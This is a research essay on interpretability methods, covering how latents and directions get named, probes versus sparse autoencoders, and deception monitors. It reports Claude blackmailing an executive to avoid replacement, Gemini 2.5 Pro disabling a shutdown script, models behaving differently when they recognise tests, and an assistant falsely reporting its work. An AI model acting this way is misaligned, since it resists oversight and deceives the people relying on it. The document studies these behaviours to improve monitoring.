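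The researchers checked whether latent 1085 also carries information about the first letter. Its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Ablating only the part of its direction that it doesn't share with the probe had no significant effect. Both names are therefore misleading, because latent 6510 has exceptions that are hard to guess from "starts with S", and "short" omits the first-letter information that latent 1085 also carries.

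The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the main latents are inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has moved information about the first letter to a later position in the text.

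The researchers found the gap by comparing latent 6510 with a probe they trained on labelled words. A "deception" latent could have similar gaps. For example, it might miss invented references if the dictionary has a separate latent for those. Nobody has a complete list of deceptive texts to check the latent against.

### Near misses and rival names

Some researchers have begun to use stricter tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses examples from separate articles for writing labels and for testing them. The language model that writes a label is given up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the latent's range. The negative examples include passages that activate a latent with a similar direction but not the latent under test. Two language models from different companies each write labels and test the other's.

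This procedure still selects passages by whether a latent is active on them. For a name like "deception", researchers can also choose texts by their content, including some that resemble deception but aren't deceptive. This gives them the discriminant evidence that psychologists expect of a test. They should also compare the name with alternatives, since a label that does better than random guessing may still do worse than another label.

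The table shows how this could work, using invented numbers. The researcher has 100 texts of each kind and counts how many activate a latent labelled "deception". The rival name is "false statement".

| Kind of text | Latent active (of 100) | Should "deception" be active? | Should "false statement" be active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie meant to mislead the reader | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| A true statement meant to mislead | 20 | Yes | No |
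| A character's lie in a novel | 70 | No | Yes |
| Sarcasm that is literally false | 60 | No | Yes |
| An honest error | 80 | No | Yes |
| An ordinary true statement | 4 | No | No |

A standard test would use only the first and last rows. The latent is active on 90 percent of the lies and inactive on 96 percent of the ordinary statements, so "deception" would have a balanced accuracy of 93 percent. With all six rows, the latent is active on 110 of the 200 deceptive texts and inactive on 186 of the other 400, so the balanced accuracy of "deception" is 51 percent, barely above chance. The latent is active on 300 of the 400 false statements and inactive on 176 of the other 200 texts, which gives "false statement" a balanced accuracy of 81.5 percent.

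The researcher should decide in advance what would refute the name. She might commit to dropping "deception" if the latent is active on more than 30 of the honest errors or fewer than 50 of the misleading truths. In the invented results, the name fails both tests by far more than sampling error, which is at most about 10 percentage points for a row of 100 texts. Without such a commitment, she could explain away any result, for example by deciding that honest errors are a kind of self-deception.

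Another name might fit even better than "false statement." The latent misses 100 of the 400 false statements, perhaps because of absorption or because it responds to something narrower, such as claims that contradict common knowledge. The table covers only texts that the model reads, so to claim that the latent marks the model's own deception, the researcher would need similar rows for texts that the model writes.

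### "Functional emotions" in Claude

Psychological names are harder to test because the same word can stand for a concept, a passing state or a lasting trait. "Fear" might name what a model represents when it reads about a frightened person, or a condition the model itself is in. The most detailed recent example is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words.

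For each emotion word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. To get one direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

Several tests used examples other than those that had produced the names. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the reading along the "terrified" direction in the later layers. Only the dose changed, so the direction does not merely respond to frightening words. But the user is not terrified, and the result also fits the name "danger". Similarly, the reading along the "surprised" direction jumped when Claude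 noticed that a contract the user had mentioned was not attached, but Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this direction may respond to violated assumptions in general.

The steering results are stronger evidence. In one scenario, Claude works as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. The researchers then steered it at a strength equal to 5 percent of the average size of an activation:

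| Direction | Blackmail when added | Blackmail when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate, so being an unpleasant emotion does not by itself explain the effect of "desperate". The experiment used an earlier version of the model because the final version identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

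The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. The directions mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the same directions applied to Claude, the user and fictional characters. The researchers then trained a probe on dialogues in which speakers expressed, hid or did not mention their emotions. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But the ordinary documents with the highest readings had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe might have learned quirks of its training data, and they did not call it a detector of hidden emotional states.

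Their wording is careful in most places. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and that arise through representations of emotion concepts. They state that these may work very differently from human emotions and do not imply any subjective experience. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that models may naturally develop "internal machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology".

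In May 2026, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, spoke at the Vatican about his team's research. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that they find "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and immediately added, "I don't know what that means". He did not say which experiments he meant, but if he meant these, he left out the word "concepts". "Internal states" also suggests something that persists in the model, which the researchers had looked for and not found. A listener could reasonably have concluded that Claude has something like grief, whereas the paper shows that Claude represents grief and that such representations affect what it does.

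Two psychologists who study emotion think that even the paper's term goes too far. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) argues that emotions have two functions, which are to interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and to reorganise how the person processes everything else. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does some of the first but see no sign of the second. They describe the directions as "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts".

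Goldenberg and Gross argue that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent "fear" direction looks more like a concept than an emotion. This argument is weakened by the method used to find the direction, since averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single direction however much the individual cases vary. Their argument about reorganisation is better, and researchers could test it. Goldenberg and Gross would change their minds if emotion-like representations produced sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of response a model gives. They assert that Claude's attention does not narrow but report no measurement of it, which researchers could make by steering Claude towards fear and recording which parts of the text its attention heads then draw on. Sofroniew and colleagues had already addressed the requirement that such changes be sustained,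 pointing out that a language model can look up earlier text whenever it needs to and so may not have to maintain a state.

Both sides therefore agree that Claude represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour, but they disagree about whether this justifies the word "emotion", even when qualified as "functional". The Ideas Letter objects that nobody would credit a novel with functional emotions. Claude differs from a novel, however, in that it takes actions, such as sending blackmail emails. "Representations of emotion concepts" is the safer name because it describes the results without settling the dispute.

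### Concepts and traits

Some psychological names for latents may not refer to concepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the Claude 3 Sonnet latent for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters or agrees excessively. People can flatter their boss without thinking about flattery, or even having a concept of it, so the latent might mark a way of behaving rather than a concept.

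Chalmers adds that other latents might correspond to whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or to attitudes, such as uncertainty. One-word labels hide these differences. If latents for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if the complete proposition is known, the model might be treating it as a goal, a fact or a supposition.

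Researchers can test some of these possibilities separately. If the latent stands for the concept of sycophancy, it should be active when Claude reads an essay about flattery at a royal court. If it marks Claude's own behaviour, it should be active when Claude praises a bad poem, even if nobody has mentioned flattery. Activity in both cases could mean that the latent stands for a concept that helps guide behaviour, or that it responds to something simpler that the two cases share.

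The emotion study suggests one candidate, warmth, which may be part of what looks like sycophancy but is also present in honest encouragement. The "loving" direction had high readings in the most sycophantic parts of Claude's answers. Adding it made Claude encourage a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future, and subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. Testing Claude with a good poem would help to separate warmth from sycophancy. If the "sycophancy" latent is just as active when Claude gives deserved praise, it needs another name.

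## Deciding what a representation can be relied on for

A latent with the wrong name can still be useful. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" responds to false statements of every kind, including honest errors. An editor could use it to find passages that need fact-checking. A company that wants to know when its model lies to customers would get many false alarms. An inspector certifying that the model never lies would need much more evidence than this latent can provide.

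### Matching the evidence to the use

The table shows which of the five claims each of four common uses needs.

| Use | Decodable | Recurring unit | Used by the model | Correctly named | Holds in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Helpful | No | No | No | No |
| Explaining one behaviour | Yes | Only if the explanation refers to a single unit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring a deployed model | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
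| Certifying that a property is absent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A representation needs the least support when it is used only to suggest a hypothesis, because researchers can test the hypothesis by other means. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe a latent that separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUROC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on punctuation. This led them to count how the texts ended. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so the data set contained an accidental clue. This finding doesn't depend on whether the language model has a unit for punctuation.

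To explain one behaviour, researchers need to intervene on the model. Suppose an assistant falsely tells a user that it has saved a file, and a researcher thinks a "deception" direction is responsible. She has to show that changing the direction changes this reply, and that "deception" describes the direction better than other labels do. Her explanation can be right even if the direction plays no part in other lies. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers often call a component "the mechanism" after showing only that it is sufficient, which they do by inserting its activation into a run where the behaviour was absent. Testing whether the component is necessary requires a separate experiment, in which researchers remove it from a run where the behaviour was present.

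A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the direction the monitor reads, just as a barometer helps predict storms without causing them. But it has to keep working on new conversations, and it has to detect what its operators think it detects.

To certify that a property is absent, a researcher must establish all five claims and also show that the model has no other way to produce the behaviour. Suppose a detector catches all of 300 known lies. A detector that missed 1 percent of lies would catch all 300 only about 5 percent of the time, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1 percent. But this applies only to lies like those 300. Certification would also have to cover kinds of lie that nobody thought to include, and lies that come from a disposition that doesn't depend on any "deception" item in the model.

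Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest matching evidence to the task, based on how precisely the task requires researchers to recover the model's variables. Suppose a layer stores sentiment and topic in two numbers, and a method returns two different mixtures of them. A linear classifier for sentiment works just as well on the mixtures, because it can undo the mixing. Steering requires knowing which group of dimensions belongs to the concept. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing the rest requires the individual variables, so a decomposition that is good enough for a classifier may be too crude for editing.

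### Carrying a finding over to new texts

A finding that a direction tracks a property carries over to new cases if whatever connected the two before still connects them. In one failure reported by Kantamneni and colleagues, a latent in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent was also more active on the English phrase than on any of its translations in a test of 15 languages, and it wasn't active on the French one at all.

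They also considered whether the scores had dropped because their probes relied on irrelevant latents that happened to fit the training data. To test this, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance for each of three tasks, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the score on translated "living room" sentences by 0.024 and on a second task by 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drops, so the relevant latents themselves had failed to generalize.

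Someone who had tested the latent only in English could have accurately reported that it detects living rooms almost perfectly. That result still holds for English, but because the latent fails in French, its name should be narrowed to "the English phrase *living room*".

### When further training changes the network

The connection can also break when the network changes. Companies often train a model further after researchers have studied it, and a direction is a list of numbers that refers to one version of the model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) examined how reinforcement learning affected such a direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Nabi collected 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at each of the model's 28 layers. At the best layer, the resulting direction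 separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.00, matching a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions.

Nabi then repeated the analysis on a public version of the model that someone else had trained further on school mathematics. Newly fitted probes still reached 1.00, but the cosine similarity between the old and new mean differences averaged 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 around the middle of the network. The similarity between the two models' activations for the same prompt also fell, from 0.99 in the first layer to 0.49 in the last. The information was still decodable, but in most layers a different direction separated the groups.

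Nabi never applied the old direction to the new model, so these results don't show whether it still works there, which someone with a monitor already in place needs to know. A similarity of 0.45 may or may not be enough, depending on how much scores vary within each group. Suppose the two groups' averages in the new model are 40 units apart along the new direction. Along the old direction, they are 0.45 × 40 = 18 units apart. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 3, the old direction still separates the groups almost perfectly. If the standard deviation is 18, the AUROC is about 0.76.

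Part of the change may also have little to do with training. Within the original model, the mean difference and the probe's direction had an average similarity of only 0.85, because several directions separate the groups almost equally well. Nabi did not measure how far unrelated directions had moved, so the study can't show whether this one changed more than the rest of the space. The two groups also differ in vocabulary, and a classifier that only counted words was 96 percent accurate. The new probe may therefore be detecting the prompt's vocabulary rather than anything about reasoning.

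It is easy to test whether a direction still works after further training, and some directions do. The truth direction in *Social Priors*, for example, still worked on fine-tuned versions of its model. Anyone who relies on a direction should test it on labelled examples after each round of training, because fitting a new probe only shows that the information is still there, not that the old direction still works. If training optimises a model against a measure, that measure may stop tracking its target.

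### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommend choosing a practical goal, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. They call this pragmatic interpretability.

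In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. This showed that the original result was misleading, and the researchers didn't need a complete account of the model to find that out. But the interpretation of the 8 percent figure depends partly on whether the direction represents only what its name describes. If it also carried general caution, subtracting it would make the model less careful as well as less aware of the test.

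In a second example, set in a simulated computer environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not need access to the model's activations or a search for a "self-preservation" feature.

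The team changed direction after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 reducing the error in how they reconstruct activations, but Nanda and colleagues write that it was unclear what a smaller error meant in practice. Researchers at the company had also expected probes built on a few latents to generalise better than ordinary linear probes, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to fit accidental patterns.

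Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and kept certain jailbreaks out of the training data. They also made harmful-looking text harmless, for example by asking only how many words it contained. Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks and data sets. A single autoencoder latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together fit them and did well on similar new examples, but were clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

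Smith and colleagues left open why the autoencoder has no latent for harmful intent. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe combines many other concepts and the autoencoder is correct to lack such a latent. Or Gemma may represent it as a single concept that the autoencoder failed to learn. The probe is useful either way, but calling it "the harmful-intent feature" would assume the second explanation, which the experiment does not establish.

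Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They tested whether adding probes built on latents to a set of five ordinary methods improved performance. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose the latent-based probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes gave no consistent benefit with scarce or unbalanced data either. The probes also did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

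They also explain why earlier results had looked better. Probes on latents from the last word of a text beat the baselines in only 2.2 percent of cases. This rose to 19.6 percent when the latent-based probes used every word but the baselines still used only the last. When the researchers gave the baselines a suitable way to use every word too, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. In a separate post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found stronger baselines.

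One result favours the latents. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences did not match many of the labels in a standard grammar data set. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the label in 25 percent of cases. An ordinary probe also helped to reveal the problem, but on the mislabelled sentences the single latent matched the corrected labels considerably more often than the probe, which, unlike the autoencoder, had been trained on the faulty labels.

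Newer results are mixed. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic activations with known features, linear probes had an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The gap came from the autoencoders, since the features were certainly present. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reports a new type of autoencoder that beat older ones on SAEBench's sparse probing test but improved only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

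### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders have failed and succeeded at different kinds of task. The failures came when the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or steer towards it, tasks for which labelled examples or a plain prompt work well. They cite a study of 500 chosen concepts by Wu and colleagues, in which four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an autoencoder did, and both prompting and fine-tuning steered better. Rebuilding an activation cannot add information, so a classifier that uses an autoencoder's latents starts at a disadvantage.

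In the successful cases, the researcher was looking for a concept. For example, a researcher who wants to know why some news headlines get more clicks can search a dictionary for latents that predict clicks, without guessing the concepts first. Such concepts are "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher did not know which ones would be relevant. Surprise is a familiar concept, but the researcher might not have thought of it as a reason for clicks.

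This distinction explains much of the conflict between the results, but discovery covers two uses with different standards of evidence. If researchers use a latent to form the hypothesis that surprising headlines get more clicks, they can test it by having people rate new headlines for surprise. The test doesn't involve the dictionary, so it doesn't matter whether the latent matched a feature of the language model. Peng, Movva and colleagues' other main example is the search for concepts that a model represents while it writes a poem or adds numbers. Here the conclusion is about the model itself, so researchers need evidence that the model uses the latent and that the latent is named correctly.

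Peng, Movva and colleagues also accept that autoencoders may yet prove useful for known concepts, and they cite newer positive results, some of which involve lower cost. They argue that autoencoders have an advantage in some uses, but not that they must fail in others.

A newer method adds to the case for using learned representations for discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (May 2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. On a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this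 tool outperformed the baselines.

Descriptions in fluent sentences are easier to reify than one-word labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective rewards descriptions for allowing the activation to be rebuilt, and does not directly reward them for being faithful. They therefore checked their case studies with other methods, which is a good example of using a representation to suggest a hypothesis and then looking for separate evidence.

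### What success on tested cases leaves open

Joshi and colleagues object that researchers cannot tell from success on a chosen task when a method will fail. Two explanations of a model can do equally well on every test and then differ on the next case. On their account, researchers can predict failures only if they know which structure a method has recovered and what has to stay the same for the method to keep working. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question. They regard the poor results with latents on shifted data as a reason to improve how researchers constrain and evaluate autoencoders, not to discard them.

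The "living room" latent supports their point. High scores on English sentences did not reveal the problem, but anyone who had established that the latent responds to the English phrase could have predicted the failure in French. But nothing guaranteed that the linear probes for harmful requests had recovered the right structure, and they still generalised better than the latents. Guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data, such as that sentiment and topic vary separately, which can be hard to check in real text.

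The two sides agree on more than their names imply. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly reason about lying, and then miss strategic deception. They recommend testing on different data, and they accept correct predictions from a hypothesis about the model as a measure of progress. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether researchers should understand a representation before relying on it, or use it and look for failures. The second approach suits cases where a failure does little harm and is easy to see. Researchers can't use it to certify that a model is free of hidden deception, because they wouldn't see the failures that matter.

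Anthropic, which did much of the early work on dictionaries, has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text reveals less. Another is a growing need to investigate incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets.

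Lindsey's priorities include monitoring activations and explaining particular incidents. Both require more evidence than using a representation to suggest hypotheses. As laboratories turn to practical work, it will matter more whether a direction in activation space is labeled correctly and still works on new cases.

### A worked case

The following example shows how the tests fit together. All of its numbers are invented.

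A company's assistant opens files for staff and reports which ones it opened. Some reports name a file it didn't open, and the company wants an alarm for these. Its researchers give the model reasons to mislead, collect true and false reports, and balance the file names so that no word reveals whether a report is true. They compute the difference between the mean layer 20 activations for true and false reports and call it the "deception" direction. The AUROC scores below come from reports they did not use to compute it.

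| Test | Invented result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | AUROC of 0.99; an alarm set to go off on 1% of true reports catches 90% of false ones | False reports are decodable |
| Control | AUROC of 0.60 with random labels for each pair of files | The probe did not simply memorise files |
| Null model | No score above 0.56 in 239 randomised copies | Training contributed to the result |
| Seeds | A matching latent in 4 of 10 autoencoders | Weak evidence for a recurring unit |
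| Steering | False reports fall from 30% to 12%; with random directions they stay between 27% and 33% | The direction affects false reports |
| Near misses | Alarms on 6% of honest mistakes and 15% of true but misleading reports | "Deception" is too broad a name |
| Transfer | The alarm catches 84% of false reports in Korean, but 41% of false claims to have run a test | The result extends to Korean better than to other lies |
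| Further training | The old direction catches 71%, and a newly fitted one 90% | The alarm needs updating |

These results support at most the claim that, in the version tested, a direction in layer 20 distinguishes accurate reports from reports that contradict the model's record of which file it opened, and that subtracting this direction makes these false reports less common.

The results do not support the shorter claim "We found the model's deception feature." "The" implies that nothing else is responsible, but 12 percent of reports remain false after the researchers subtract the direction. "Feature" implies a separate unit, which only four of the ten autoencoders suggest. "Deception" includes misleading truths and false claims about tests, most of which the alarm misses.

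The company can use the direction as an alarm for false file reports, but it has to consider how rare they are. Suppose 1 report in 1,000 is false. Among a million reports, 1,000 are false and the alarm catches 900 of them. It also goes off on 1 percent of the 999,000 true reports, which is 9,990 false alarms. The share of correct alarms is

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

An employee who treated each alarm as proof of a lie would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The alarm is still useful for deciding what to read, because the flagged reports are about 1 percent of the total but include 90 percent of the false ones. The company could compare each flagged report with the log of opened files. A second probe on the same activations would help less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

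The 8 percent figure is also uncertain. If the researchers measured the false-alarm rate on 1,000 honest reports, they saw 10 false alarms, and the actual rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The share of alarms that are correct could then be anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent. When the event being detected is rare, as lies are here, testing many honest reports is more important than adding a few lies.

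The alarm is much less useful for showing that deception is absent. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a report deliberately names the wrong file. If the alarm stays silent, that chance falls to about 9 percent. But if she suspects a true but misleading statement, which the alarm catches only 15 percent of the time, silence lowers the chance only from 50 to 46 percent, even though the probe's AUROC is 0.99.

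### Discarding a real feature

A researcher who has seen many false discoveries can also err by rejecting any representation that fails a test, because every test misses some real features. If five independent tests each correctly pass 80 percent of real features, only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, will pass all five, and the researcher will discard the rest.

Many failures have ordinary explanations, such as a dictionary lacking a latent for something the network represents. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes for harmful requests generalised worse on reconstructed activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Real features can also fail a test because they are rare or because a backup pathway hides the effect of ablating them.

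Researchers should find out how often real features fail a test, for instance by running it on synthetic data where the features are known. Suppose half of all real features fail to recur across seeds, compared with 90 percent of spurious ones. If a researcher initially gives a feature a 50 percent chance of being real, a failure should lower her estimate to about 36 percent, which justifies more testing but not rejecting the feature.

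A failed test also counts mainly against the claim it tests. In the worked case, only four of ten autoencoders had a latent matching the "deception" direction. This is a good reason not to call the direction a feature, but the company doesn't need a latent that recurs across autoencoders to detect false file reports. If it switched off the alarm because of that result, it would lose a tool that catches 90 percent of those reports.
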